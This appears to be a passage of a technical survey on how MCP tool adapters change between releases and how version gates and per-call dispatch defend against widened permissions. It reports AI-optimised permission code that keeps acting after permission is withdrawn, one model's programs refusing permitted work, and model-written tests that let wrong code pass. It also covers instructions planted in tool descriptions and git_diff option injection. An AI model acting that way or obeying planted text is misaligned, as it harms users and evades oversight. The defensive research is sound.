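A tool can appear in several rows. Desktop Commander's `shell` belongs in the first row. Opened objects were almost as common as new named fields and are easier for a reviewer to miss. Only one default changed, but this is weak evidence that defaults seldom change, because a schema doesn't have to declare them.

The 412 figure is high partly because it is based on treating every argument as authority-bearing, so a larger maximum page size would count. However, it excludes incompatible changes that widened something, such as a new required field.

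The later releases also contained 907 tools that the earlier ones lacked, an average of 1.6 per pair, though a few large releases could account for much of the total. Some of these may be renamed tools, and others may only repeat what the agent could already do another way. Even so, new tools were more than twice as common as compatible widenings of old ones, so a reviewer with little time should probably start with the new tools.

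### Which widenings involve authority

Ameur and colleagues first used a program that searches field names for words that suggest authority, to distinguish arguments like `shell` from arguments like page size. The program flagged 84 of the 580 compatible changes as adding or widening an authority-bearing argument.

Two of the researchers then checked the program's judgement. They separately labelled 176 arguments, 44 that the program had flagged and 132 that it had not, without seeing its answers or using AI suggestions. They gave the same label in 84% of cases, and a third researcher settled the 29 disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67. Most disagreements arose because one researcher had answered "unsure", and only four were direct contradictions.

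According to the final labels, a quarter of the arguments the program flagged carried no authority, and the program found at most 60% of the arguments that did. It missed `saveScript` and `webhook.headers`, among others. Correcting these errors left 66 of the 84 flagged changes and added 10 that the program had missed, for a total of 76. The researchers call this total a minimum because they looked for missed arguments only among newly added ones, so they could have overlooked an existing argument that began accepting more values.

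Those 76 changes are about 13% of the compatible changes. Every annotator was one of the study's authors, and they had discarded an earlier round of labels because it defined authority too narrowly. Other annotators might classify some changes differently, especially those involving arguments that identify an object.

### A few packages account for most cases

The 84 flagged changes came from six servers. One, which automates mobile devices, accounted for 42 of them, mostly because a release added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The error-tracking server that added a region address to 15 tools accounted for another 20. The other four servers accounted for the remaining 22.

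Counting upgrades instead of tools reduces the effect of such bulk edits. Flagged changes occurred in 20 of the 228 third-party pairs (about 9%). This rate is closer to what a user experiences, since someone who upgrades a server gets all its altered tools at once.

The official reference servers supplied more than half of the pairs but only 87 of the 1,197 changes, and the program flagged none of those 87. Thirty-four of their compatible changes widened something, apparently mostly by letting in undeclared fields. The reference servers mainly demonstrate the protocol, so their maintainers may have less reason to add features than a company with customers. A survey of official servers alone would have made authority-bearing widenings look almost nonexistent.

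Ameur and colleagues say their pilot shows that such widenings exist but does not estimate a rate for all MCP servers. In the full sample, 14.5% of compatible changes had a flagged widening. To see how much this result depends on particular packages, they repeatedly drew new sets of packages at random from the sample, and the share ranged from 3.5% to 25.2% across about the middle 95% of draws. That range does not apply to packages outside the sample. The study chose third-party servers for their popularity and left out servers reached over HTTP, which include the hosted adapters that a provider can change without any action by the user.

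The researchers fixed their sampling plan before they extracted the tool lists, but no third party holds a copy, and they refined the classifier after seeing the data. These limitations matter more for the exact counts than for the basic finding, because anyone can compare the published releases.

### From the first version to the latest

Comparing successive releases can miss how much a server changes over its lifetime. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected server names from two directories and GitHub and matched them to npm packages. They downloaded the histories of 1,461 packages and kept those they could run, which left 515 servers with 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools.

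By the latest version, maintainers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and removed or retired another 22.1%. An approval based on the original tool list would therefore be out of date for more than half of those tools. These modifications did not necessarily widen the agent's permissions, though. The most common edit in the npm packages was a new tool description, which may leave permissions unchanged.

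The 54.6% also leaves out added tools, because its denominator is the tools present at the start. Adding a tool was the second most common edit on npm. The average server gained tools over its history, and the average number of parameters and length of descriptions also rose. So adapters typically grow, which fits the 907 added tools in the SchemaCaps pilot.

It is hard to calculate a rate of widening from Liu and colleagues' categories because some combine changes that widen what an agent may send with changes that narrow it. One category includes both stricter and looser limits on a parameter, and another includes both optional parameters that became required and required ones that became optional. Added optional parameters have their own category, and they were among the six most common edits both on npm and on Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers.

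Liu and colleagues also had an AI model alter servers over five rounds, after which GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 14% lower on the same tasks. The scores measure how well agents cope with changed tools, and a change can lower them without giving an agent any new authority.

The sample probably understates some kinds of change and overstates others, because it could include only packages that still ran. A package that survives for many versions may have a more active maintainer than one that disappeared.

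### What the public registry records

*Same Name, Different Server*, the largest of the four studies, covers all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, with 72,606 version records. Each record contains a description of the server, the packages that implement it and any web addresses where it runs. The study does not cover the servers' tools, because the registry has no field for tool definitions. If a maintainer adds `shell` to a tool, the registry entry can stay the same apart from the version number.

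Of the 21,643 servers in the registry, 8,900 had published more than one version. Of these, 4,547 (51.1%, or 21% of the registry) had changed their description, packages or addresses at some point.

The census classifies a change as silent when the server's identifiers stay the same but its meaning or destination changes. Of the multi-version servers, 40.6% had changed silently. Any rewritten description qualifies, even if the maintainer only corrected a typo, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs, or about nine in ten of those with a silent change.

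The 370 servers that moved to a different host, 4.2% of the 8,900, are more relevant to security. A client that follows such a move sends its requests, and possibly its credentials, to a machine the user did not choose. Most of the moves were probably routine migrations, but the registry cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover. The result does not depend on a few very active publishers. One server had published 1,159 versions, but counting at most 20 updates per server barely changed the share that had moved.

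The census also used a scanner to search the source code of 6,699 multi-version servers for patterns that suggest security problems. Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (the probability of having one divided by the probability of not having one). If 10% of the unchanged servers had such a finding, for example, about 25% of the changed ones would, which is about 2.5 times the risk.

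This association doesn't mean that changing a description makes a server insecure. The census suggests that a careless development process may cause both. A server with many releases has also had more chances to change its entry, and it may have more code in which the scanner can find something. The ratio comes from a simple comparison of two groups, and a separate analysis in the census found that servers with more files had higher odds of a finding.

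The findings have little to do with permission widening. Among all scanned servers with a high-severity finding, about 86% had one for accepting network connections without proper authentication. When the census author checked a sample of these by hand, 71% were real.

### Changes come early and unevenly

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, with up to six observations a day. Of 18,748 servers with enough observations, 75.2% never changed any part of their entry. The most active 5% made 61% of the changes.

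This lower rate of change is compatible with the census, whose percentage covers only servers that had published at least two versions, over a period of up to 11 months. Bharti included servers with a single version and tracked them for less than three months. As a share of the whole registry, the census's changed servers come to 21%, close to Bharti's 24.8%, though the two studies track different fields.

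The uneven distribution also affects estimates of how long an approval lasts. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If each change affected a new server, 36% of entries would have changed within a month, but Bharti found that only about 12% had, because the same servers kept changing. A client that checks for changes should therefore get many alerts from a few servers and none from most.

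New servers changed most often. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their arrival to at least their tenth week, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Similarly, in the census, half of the servers that ever changed did so on the day they first appeared. A server that a user approves soon after its release is therefore more likely to change shortly afterward.

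Bharti also found 861 servers that state their number of tools in the registry description. Maintainers raised this number 248 times and lowered it 17 times. One server's stated count went from 8 to 27 in a day, but the median change was about 11%. Maintainers report these numbers themselves, and they may be more likely to advertise new tools than to disclose removals. The upward trend still agrees with the studies that counted actual tools.

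### The percentages measure different things

The headline figures from these studies can look like competing estimates of the same rate, but each has its own definition and denominator:

| Study | What counts as a change | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameur and colleagues | A wider input schema that still accepts all old calls | Compatible schema changes | 71% |
| Liu and colleagues | A tool from the first version that is different or gone in the latest | Tools in the first version | 54.6% |
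| *Same Name, Different Server* | A new description, package or address in the registry | Servers with several versions | 51.1% |
| Bharti | Any difference in the registry entry | Servers observed over at least ten intervals | 24.8% |

Only the study in the first row measures widening. If a server adds `shell` to an existing tool, Ameur and colleagues count a widening, and Liu and colleagues count a modified tool if the tool was there from the start. The census counts a change only if the maintainer also edits the registry description, packages or addresses. Correcting a spelling mistake in that description therefore counts as a silent change in the census, but not as a change in either study of tools.

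### What changes in the API specifications

Adapters are regenerated from changed API specifications, so the histories of those specifications indicate how much new authority a generator would have to handle. In *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, Serbout and Pautasso (2024) examined 3,075 APIs with OpenAPI documents on GitHub. Using a comparison program, they found 506,273 differences across 16,053 version changes.

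The most common compatible change was a new path, an address in the API that can offer one or more operations. Developers added paths 37,928 times, in 71% of the APIs, and removed them without a deprecation notice 15,877 times. They also added 12,794 optional request parameters and 19,814 optional fields in the data that clients send. A generator that loads every endpoint would turn the new paths into tools and the new parameters and fields into arguments.

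Version numbers are an unreliable guide to whether a release adds paths. Of the 2,881 version changes that added a path, 985 were at patch level, meaning that only the last part of the number changed. Semantic versioning reserves patch releases for compatible bug fixes. A maintainer who regenerates the adapter without review after every patch release would pick up the added operations.

These figures don't describe APIs in general either. Serbout and Pautasso kept only APIs with at least ten valid commits and at least one new version that changed how the API works, which excluded stable APIs. They also searched public repositories, where some of the documents belong to small or abandoned projects.

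Security requirements often lag behind this growth. Muñoz Hurtado, Serbout and Pautasso (2025), in *Mining Security Documentation Practices in OpenAPI Descriptions*, counted how many operations in each specification declare that the caller must authenticate. Of about 2,440 APIs with more than ten commits, 939 changed in size while the number of operations with a declared requirement stayed the same. In another 431, that number grew less, or shrank more, than the total number of operations. Where these APIs were growing, some of the new operations had no declared requirement.

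The new operations may still have required a login, since a service can enforce one that its specification omits. But a reviewer who compares the old and new security sections will find nothing to review. The count also misses changes in scope. An operation that required `invoices.read` and now requires `invoices.write` counts as one secured operation both before and after.

### How to isolate regenerated adapters

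None of the four studies of MCP servers compared above separates adapters that a machine regenerated from those that people edited, so their results apply to updates in general. Mastouri and colleagues found OpenAPI generation in only about 4.5% of the official servers they examined. At that rate, the 39 packages in the SchemaCaps pilot would include about two generated ones. Regenerated adapters could widen much more often than hand-edited ones, because a generator includes every operation by default. They could also widen less often, if maintainers keep strict lists of permitted operations. The release histories are consistent with both possibilities.

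To settle this, a study would need the API specification and tool list from before and after each release, the generator's version and settings, and the scopes the adapter requests. Researchers could then tell whether a new argument came from a change to the API, a new generator version or a manual edit. They could also compare generated adapters with hand-written ones for similar services.

Researchers could do part of this with existing data. They could take the histories that Serbout and Pautasso collected, run a generator on each version with fixed settings, and check whether each tool list is wider than the last. *EVOSCAT* (2025), a paper on a tool for visualising software histories, describes a related dataset that records an API's size and security coverage at each commit. The experiment would measure what a generator produces by default, but not what maintainers would remove before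 publishing.

The census recovered 69,027 tool declarations from the source code of 4,238 repositories, but only for a single date. Researchers could repeat its method for every release and note which repositories contain generated code. This would give a history of the regenerated tools that have actually been published.

Some changes would still be missing because they happen outside any release. In the 77-day test described in *ProbeID*, the list of directories a file server may access changed on day 69, although the server's version stayed the same. The cause was a change on the researchers' own computer.

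## Experiments on changed defaults and AI-rewritten code

Release histories list what maintainers changed, but finding out how a change affects an agent's calls requires running the software. Two studies from autumn 2026 did this, though neither tested regenerated adapters. Kim and Kang sent identical tool calls to different ordinary releases of real MCP servers and recorded the effects. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI models repair programs after upgrades to Python, Node.js and SQLite, and measured how many faulty repairs passed a pre-release check.

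### A default that changed from public to private

GitHub deliberately changed the default for `create_repository` from public in version 1.3.0 to private in version 1.4.0 as a security fix. SamMorrowDrums (2026) warned in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* that automated workflows could expose source code and configuration by omitting the optional `private` argument. The maintainers merged the fix on 15 June, and GitHub (2026) published it two days later. The new tool definition lists true as the default for `private`, so a model can create a private repository by leaving the argument out.

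Kim and Kang ran both versions unmodified, with a recorder in place of GitHub's API so the tests created no real repositories. The versions differed only when the call left out `private`. When the call set `private` to true, both requested a private repository.

The upgrade made the tool safer, so the danger arises when a model writes a call using the 1.4.0 definition but version 1.3.0 runs it, perhaps because an administrator has rolled back to the older release. The user approves a private repository but gets a public one, even though the call is valid and nobody has altered it.

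Microsoft's Azure MCP Server had a similar change in its tool for creating Redis data stores. Version 2.0.0-beta.31 always turned public network access on, whereas beta.32 added an option to control it and left access off by default. Kim and Kang confirmed the difference with 30 pairs of calls that left the option out. Setting the option explicitly may not help, because the older version doesn't read it.

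The repairs to the reference Git server and DBHub closed specific loopholes without changing the tool definitions. The Git server's `git_diff` tool takes a target to compare against. Version 2025.11.25 passed targets beginning with a dash to Git as options, so a value such as `--output=notes.txt` made Git write a file. Version 2025.12.18 rejected the same kind of value in all three paired runs. DBHub 0.22.2 changed a database in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five runs. SQLite's `PRAGMA user_version = 5` can make such a change because it alters a stored number without using the usual write commands.

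A call can also reach the wrong data. In a test with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, a model requested the task list of an empty session. The connection dropped, and in all three runs the reconnected call went to a different session and returned the task stored there.

### Calls that wait while the adapter changes

These mismatches require a delay between when a model forms a call and when an adapter runs it. Permission prompts create such delays, since a user may take minutes or hours to answer.

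Kim and Kang tested this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. They built a tool that sent something to a safe recipient by default. The model read the tool's definition and formed a call without arguments. While the call was waiting for permission, Kim and Kang changed the server's default to a protected recipient, and the server sent the standard notice that its tools had changed. Codex kept the old call. Across four patterns of update, all 12 held calls had the changed effect. Six control calls, made with a stable or compatible server, had the original effect, and two more under strict controls stopped without any effect.

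Kim and Kang built the tool to demonstrate the problem, so the result is not evidence of how often real agents encounter it. Their experiment is still the closest to regeneration, because the new version introduced the harmful default. If a maintainer regenerates an adapter while a call is waiting, the user may approve the call based on a definition that no longer applies.

Mismatches can also occur when busy services run several copies of an adapter, as they often do, because some copies are old and some new during an update. Kim and Kang ran two copies of each GitHub release behind HAProxy, a program that distributes requests among servers, and had it choose copies at random. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, it requested a public repository. Keeping each client on the same copy or setting `private` explicitly prevented this.

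In another deployment, a gateway called ContextForge stored a catalogue of tools and sat in front of four copies of the server. A model wrote a name-only call from the 1.4.0 definition, and Kim and Kang replaced all four copies with version 1.3.0 before the call went through. Every call that waited through the rollback requested a public repository. The gateway still offered the tool under the same name, so users had no reason to suspect that different code was running.

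Instructing the model to write out every safe value protects only against the defaults that the instruction covers. In a test of this approach, the calls included the safe values, but 9 of the 16 completed calls still ran on a different release from the one whose definition the model had seen.

### Deciding which version may run a waiting call

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of attacks through tool updates, argues that permission should follow the code that actually runs. Kim and Kang's remedy, which they call formation-consistent dispatch, applies this to individual calls:

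1. When the model forms a call, the program that hosts the model stores the arguments, the definition the model read and the exact adapter version behind it.
2. The host writes a contract for the call, which limits the operation, the destination, the resource and how widely the result may be exposed. For a call with only the name `project-x`, the contract allows the creation of that repository on GitHub, with private as the maximum exposure.
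3. Before another release can take over calls automatically, a program reads its source code and produces a summary of the effects it could have. The program follows a profile, a set of rules that a person has reviewed for that particular tool.
4. The host applies the summary to the call's arguments. If every possible effect fits the contract, the host records that release as a permitted successor.
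5. The original version runs the call if it can. The successor may run it only after the original has fully retired, which requires that no earlier call is still in progress or has an unknown outcome. A final check confirms that the code about to run is the version in the record.

For GitHub's server, the profile locates the code that reads `private` and traces the value to the request that creates the repository. Both releases use the value in the call or, if there is none, the default, which is true in 1.4.0 and false in 1.3.0. With the arguments `{name: project-x}`, the summary for 1.3.0 yields a public repository, which exceeds the contract, so 1.3.0 cannot become a successor. If the call also sets `private` to true, both summaries yield a private repository and 1.3.0 is acceptable. The host therefore decides for each call whether a release is safe.

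In symbols, let C be the contract for a call and S the summary of what a successor might do with it. The host records the successor only if

actual effects ⊆ S ⊆ C.

The software checks that S lies within C. It takes the first inclusion on trust from the people who reviewed the profile.

Kim and Kang compared this remedy with simpler policies using six calls that were formed under 1.4.0 and approved by users. Three calls set `private` to true and three left it out. Kim and Kang then retired 1.4.0, leaving 1.3.0 as the replacement.

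| Policy | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls without `private` completed | Calls that need new approval | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only the exact original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Refuse the new release for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Accept the new release for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Decide for each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

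Exact pinning and blanket denial were safe, but they stopped three harmless calls. Blanket approval let every call through, including three that requested public repositories. Deciding call by call avoided both problems. The six calls were two calls repeated three times each, and Kim and Kang had chosen the two to differ. The table therefore shows that the method can separate them, but not how many approvals it would save in a real deployment.

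The remedy also fixes the list of permitted versions when the model forms the call. Kim and Kang tested this with an upgrade from 1.4.0 to 1.5.0 that was safe for the call. When the host had recorded 1.5.0 at the start, the call ran on it in all three trials. When the evidence that 1.5.0 was safe arrived later, the old call never ran on it, and the model had to form a new one. This rule is stricter than necessary if a user only cares about the effect, but it makes sense if the approval also covered the specific code and the credentials it can use. Kim and Kang accept that some organisations may prefer to approve any future version that meets the contract.

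### What the reviewed profiles assume

Writing a profile takes expert work, so the method is practical only if one profile lasts for many releases. Kim and Kang tested four profiles, one each for the Git, DBHub, GitHub and Azure servers, on 32 official releases. The profiles handled 29 without changes. The other three were DBHub releases in which the maintainers had moved the relevant code to other modules, and the software referred them to a person.

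The 16 GitHub and Azure releases are the better evidence. Kim and Kang built those two profiles from other releases and froze them before looking at the source code of the 16, and every result matched a separate check. But they chose releases around known changes in behavior, and each profile covers one narrow path through one server, so the figure of 29 out of 32 can't be used to estimate how often the method would work on an arbitrary tool.

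Each profile also makes assumptions about everything outside the code it examines. GitHub's profile takes as given the client library, the account, the organisation's settings and the API address. It analyses the code only as far as the request to create a repository, so it would miss a change in what GitHub does with that request. The people running the system must list every setting that could alter a call's meaning, and a setting they forget can change without a new version number.

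A further safeguard compares the functions that the code calls with a reviewed list. It rejected all 12 file, network and process calls that Kim and Kang inserted as a test, and it accepted four changes that only added comments. It records which functions the code calls but not the arguments passed to them, so it could have missed the hidden copy in `postmark-mcp` if the extra address went into a request the code already made. To catch that, the profile itself would have needed a rule about recipients.

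Regeneration could make profiles easier or harder to maintain. If a generator writes every handler from the same template, one profile might cover many tools. If an AI model restructures the code each time, a reviewer would probably have to check many more releases than the 3 in 32 seen here.

On a single machine, the remedy added well under a millisecond of delay per call. In a deployment spread over three virtual machines, it raised median latency by about 10 milliseconds when calls came one at a time. Under heavier load in that deployment, throughput fell to 62.7% of its level without the remedy.

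### What ordinary tests let through

Most developers run tests rather than summarise effects from source code. Chen and colleagues measured how much those tests miss when an AI model has rewritten a program.

Each of their 73 tasks begins with a small program that meets a business requirement under an old version of Python, Node.js or SQLite. Someone then upgrades that software, and a model has to repair the program so that it still meets the requirement. Documented changes affect 66 tasks, and the other seven are controls. Some changes cause an error, which is hard to overlook, but others alter the program's behavior without one. For example, Python's `sum` function became slightly more accurate, so its results may no longer match totals that a company stored earlier.

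In the main experiment, a repair was a choice among prepared code fragments, so Chen and colleagues could run every possible repair and judge it on hidden inputs. A correct repair had to meet the requirement, match the old program's output wherever the requirement constrained it, and leave the same files behind.

They then tested the repairs with the kind of check a developer might run before release. With typical inputs only, the check let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one edge input, written from the release note to test the documented change, cut this to 6.5%. Either way, the check blocked about 1% of the correct repairs. In the `sum` task, the unrepaired program passes on typical inputs and fails only on the edge input.

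The 41.0% depends on which wrong repairs are available to choose from. With a larger set of fragments, many of them obviously wrong, typical inputs released 27.8% and the edge input reduced that to 4.5%. The large drop is a more reliable finding than either starting figure. It also held on 15 groups of changes that Chen and colleagues added after first seeing the effect, where the share fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

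Because the same people wrote the edge inputs and the hidden ones, the edge inputs may have been unusually good at catching the faults that the hidden inputs check for. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the release note and the visible requirements to GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost version of GPT-5.6, without showing it the program or the hidden inputs. Using up to three inputs from the model cut the share of wrong repairs released to 7.0%, nearly as low as with the human-written input. Inputs from two smaller models were less useful.

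Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna mark inputs for which the old output was no longer required, and tried leaving those inputs out. The share of wrong repairs released rose to 15.7% because the model tended to mark the inputs that revealed the change. A maintainer who lets a model decide which differences between two adapter versions are acceptable could lose the most useful tests in the same way.

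A single edge input still tests only one point. Chen and colleagues added wrong repairs that matched the old program on typical inputs, and an average of 16.8% of these also passed the edge input test. Some had a slightly wrong threshold, and others applied an exception too broadly. The edge input and the model's inputs together caught all but 10 of 297. This matters for rug pulls because an attacker would write code that behaves normally in the expected tests.

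### Programs the models wrote themselves

A model that regenerates an adapter doesn't choose from prepared fragments, so the most relevant part of the study is an addition in which models wrote whole programs. Each of three models wrote four programs for each of 52 tasks. Among the programs that ran without an error on typical inputs but were wrong, the average shares that passed the checks were:

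| Model | Wrong programs | Passed typical inputs | Also passed the edge input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

The edge input worked well for the two smaller models but missed 48.1% of GPT-5.6 Luna's errors. Luna made fewer mistakes, and they were harder to catch. That percentage is rough because it is based on only 23 wrong programs, concentrated in nine groups of changes.

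With the edge input in place, wrong programs were released in 5.8% of all attempts by GPT-5.6 Luna, down from 8.2%. The rates for gpt-oss-20b (2.9%) and qwen3.6 (4.3%) were lower, partly because these smaller models more often failed to return a usable program. Chen and colleagues did not test a flagship model, so it is unclear whether stronger models would leave fewer errors or just errors that are harder to find.

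Each model also wrote tests for its own program. Fifteen of GPT-5.6 Luna's wrong programs passed both the typical inputs and the model's own tests, and the edge input caught only four of them. The models' tests also rejected correct programs. For gpt-oss-20b, they rejected 65% of the correct programs because the model had predicted the wrong output. Passing the tests that came with it is therefore not strong evidence that an AI-written adapter is correct.

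### From wrong results to wider permissions

*Accepted but Wrong* measures whether a program gives the right result, not whether an agent has gained authority. Many of the errors it counts, such as a badly formatted number, would not let an agent do anything new. Chen and colleagues also make no claim about web APIs. A weaker point carries over to adapters, which is that new code can pass ordinary tests even though its behavior has changed, and a test aimed at the documented change is much more likely to reveal it.

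For the invented invoice API, a typical test might create a draft with `notify` set to false, and both adapter versions would pass. The release note for version 2 should mention that the default is now true, so a tester could add an edge test that leaves `notify` out. The tester would also have to check whether the customer received an email, since the tool's response may look the same either way.

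Chen and colleagues took the expected results from the old program, and a maintainer could take them from the old adapter. One way is to record the requests that both versions send, as Kim and Kang did. That works if the adapter fills in the default itself. If the adapter sends nothing for `notify` and the service chooses the value, the two requests may be identical, so the maintainer would need a test account on the real service.

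Edge tests of this kind also work only if someone documented the change. The vendor never mentioned that `getInvoice` now sends emails, so a tester working from the release notes would not know to test for them.

### The closest tests of AI-written code

No study published in 2026 appears to measure directly how much authority an AI-written API wrapper adds when the API changes. *DeltaMCP* (Pujara, Zhu and Chen, 2026) is the closest in subject and describes a tool for updating these wrappers after API changes. The tool compares two versions of an OpenAPI document, splits the differences by endpoint, and has a specially trained model rewrite only the affected MCP tools. Pujara and colleagues designed it to keep custom safeguards that full regeneration would discard.

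Pujara and colleagues trained the model on more than 2,000 changes to Microsoft's Azure Storage API and tested it on a different Azure API. The score covered whether the code was valid, whether an agent could run the tools, and whether the tools matched the new specification. A tool that gains a dangerous argument therefore scores well as long as the specification contains that argument. The evaluation also didn't measure whether safeguards survived. They could add such a measure fairly easily, since they already have both versions of each tool.

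Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined tools that an agent writes for itself during a series of tasks. Of 222 tools written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 215 gave no correct answers on new inputs for their intended job, although the checks during the session had flagged none of them. This supports the warning about ordinary tests, but the errors are again wrong answers rather than widened permissions. Most of the tasks involved converting data or doing calculations, and the main results leave out the one session about APIs because its checks were incomplete.

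Studies of other kinds of AI-written code do measure security. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had models repeatedly repair Terraform files, which describe a company's cloud resources, including who can reach them. In 13.8% of the repair histories, a security check passed before a repair and failed after it. The figure was 3.3% under a stricter count, which required the check to go from passing for every resource to failing for every resource. They prefer the lower figure because files often describe several resources and the comparison can be ambiguous. For permissions, though, the stricter count misses too much, because it would ignore a repair that exposed one of two storage folders.

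Restructuring was the main cause, accounting for 79.0% of the cases in the broader count. This gives some support to the idea behind DeltaMCP that a model should make as few changes as possible. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, are old by now. Not every failed check means that somebody gained access, since some concern encryption or logging.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured unauthorised actions most directly, in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They gave models small programs that check permission before each protected action, and asked them to make the programs more efficient. An obvious optimisation is to reuse an earlier permission decision until the user's token changes. The optimised programs passed all the initial tests.

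Zhang and colleagues then changed the rules of the simulated service so that permission could also depend on a grant held elsewhere. Withdrawing that grant did not change the token, so a program that reused an earlier permission decision would keep acting after losing permission. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe. The original programs stayed correct because they checked the current permission every time. Programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to refuse permitted work, and those by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

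These were test programs rather than API wrappers, and the researchers designed the rule change to expose this kind of shortcut. Still, the experiment combines AI-rewritten code with a change in the service it depends on, and the researchers counted unauthorised effects independently of what the program reported. In a second set of 48 optimisation histories, a system that chose programs by their old scores, without repeating the tests, kept an unsafe program in 22 of them, though a correct alternative was available each time. Rerunning the tests under the new rules removed all 22 failures on the original test suite, but a separate set of tests still found three unsafe programs.

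## Version gates: what they catch and what they cost

Tests can reveal that a new adapter version behaves differently, but somebody still has to decide whether it may run. A version gate is a procedure for making that decision before any agent can use the new version. The evidence on gates comes from prototypes, most of which cover only part of the procedure.

### The procedure

A gate compares capability manifests. A capability manifest is a recorded list of an adapter version's operations, scopes, arguments, defaults, destinations and declared effects. A full gate would work like this:

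1. The maintainer builds a manifest for the approved version and stores it where a new release cannot overwrite it.
2. The maintainer builds one for the candidate version from its API specification, its handler code, the scopes it requests and the tool list it serves.
3. A program compares the manifests category by category. For scopes, it compares the operations they allow as well as their names.
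4. The old version keeps running in the meantime.
5. If the candidate adds nothing, the gate passes it. If it adds something, or the program cannot tell, the gate holds it until a person or a policy decides.
6. The adapter receives a credential no broader than the approved manifest.
7. The gate logs the two manifests, the differences, the decision and who made it.

Destinations belong in the manifest because a changed host can redirect data and credentials even if every tool looks the same. *Same Name, Different Server* recommends treating a new host as a breaking release that needs fresh consent. Until registries support this, clients could record each server's host and package hash at first use and report any change.

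The closest to a measured test of the whole procedure is a robotics study. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded a simulated robot's skills over six rounds. When they installed each new version immediately, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With a staged gate, it completed 67.4%, and no unsafe version went live. Running candidates in the background beside the old version revealed 40% of the faults, which isolated tests had missed.

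Qin and colleagues could also restore the old version in 79.8% of the cases where a new one went wrong after activation. Rollback would help less with an API adapter, since restoring the old code doesn't bring back a deleted invoice.

### The invoice API at the gate

Suppose the maintainer of the invented invoice adapter regenerates it for version 2 with a generator that loads every endpoint. The gate would compare these manifests:

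| Category | Approved version | Candidate version | What reveals the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | `listInvoices`, `getInvoice`, `createDraft` | Also `sendInvoice` and `deleteInvoice` | Tool list |
| Arguments of `createDraft` | `customer_id`, `amount`, `notify` | Also `webhook_url` | Input schema |
| Defaults | `notify` is false | `notify` is true | Input schema, if it declares the default |
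| Scopes | `invoices.read`, `invoices.draft` | `invoices.read`, `invoices.write` | Scopes the adapter requests |
| Destinations | The invoice service | Also any address in `webhook_url` | Input schema |
| Declared effects of `getInvoice` | Reads an invoice | Reads an invoice | Nothing, although it now emails the customer |

The gate holds the candidate because of the first five rows. The reviewer could accept part of it by regenerating the adapter without the two new operations, removing `webhook_url` and fixing `notify` at false. The scope is harder to deal with because, if the reviewer grants `invoices.write` to keep drafts working, only the adapter's missing tools stop the agent from deleting invoices.

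Keeping the old adapter running doesn't stop the service from changing. If the vendor has replaced version 1 of its API, the old adapter can no longer create drafts with its old token. The old adapter's `getInvoice` calls also trigger the emails. The new `notify` default affects the old adapter only if its handler omits the argument from the request instead of sending `false`.

No static comparison detects the email, because the tool list, schema, scopes, handler code and API specification for `getInvoice` are the same in both versions. Only a test that runs the operation and checks for an email can reveal it.

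Even a behavioural test can miss the email if it looks only at responses. *ProbeID* describes such a gate, which sends a tool up to 512 valid calls when someone first approves it and stores the responses. Later it repeats a random sample of those calls and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much. The researchers replaced ten tools with altered versions. For eight of them, a strict comparison accepted the replacement 15.4% of the time with 8 calls, 0.6% with 32, and never with 64 or more. The other two replacements always passed because none of the stored calls triggered the change. The gate never refused an unchanged tool.

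In a trial with an agent, the gate reduced the number of tasks affected by wrong values from 15 of 16 to 9. All the remaining errors came from the two tools whose faults the stored calls couldn't expose. A full check can take minutes on a slow remote tool, and every legitimate change in a tool's answers requires a new set of stored responses.

`getInvoice` would pass this gate because it still returns the same invoice. To catch the change, the maintainer would have to think to check a test customer's inbox after a read operation.

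### How many approvals each rule requires

A gate that holds too many versions takes up reviewers' time, and whether people read the approval prompts carefully is a separate problem. Ameur and colleagues counted how many approvals each of four rules would have required for the 604 releases in their pilot: full pinning, pinning only the input schema, a backward-compatibility rule, and SchemaCaps without labels, which treats every argument as authority-bearing.

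| Rule | Approvals for existing tools | Total with 907 added tools | What passes without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 2,911 | New behaviour behind an identical definition |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | 2,104 | The above, and any edit to a description |
| SchemaCaps without labels | 645 | 1,552 | The above, and schema changes that only narrow the tool |
| Backward compatibility | 617 | 1,524 | Any change that keeps old calls valid, including 412 widenings |

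Full pinning requires 807 more approvals than pinning only the schema, all of them for tools where only the description or title changed. Many of those edits are probably harmless, but the model reads the description, so a provider can use it to plant instructions. SchemaCaps ignores descriptions and would need a separate check to catch planted instructions.

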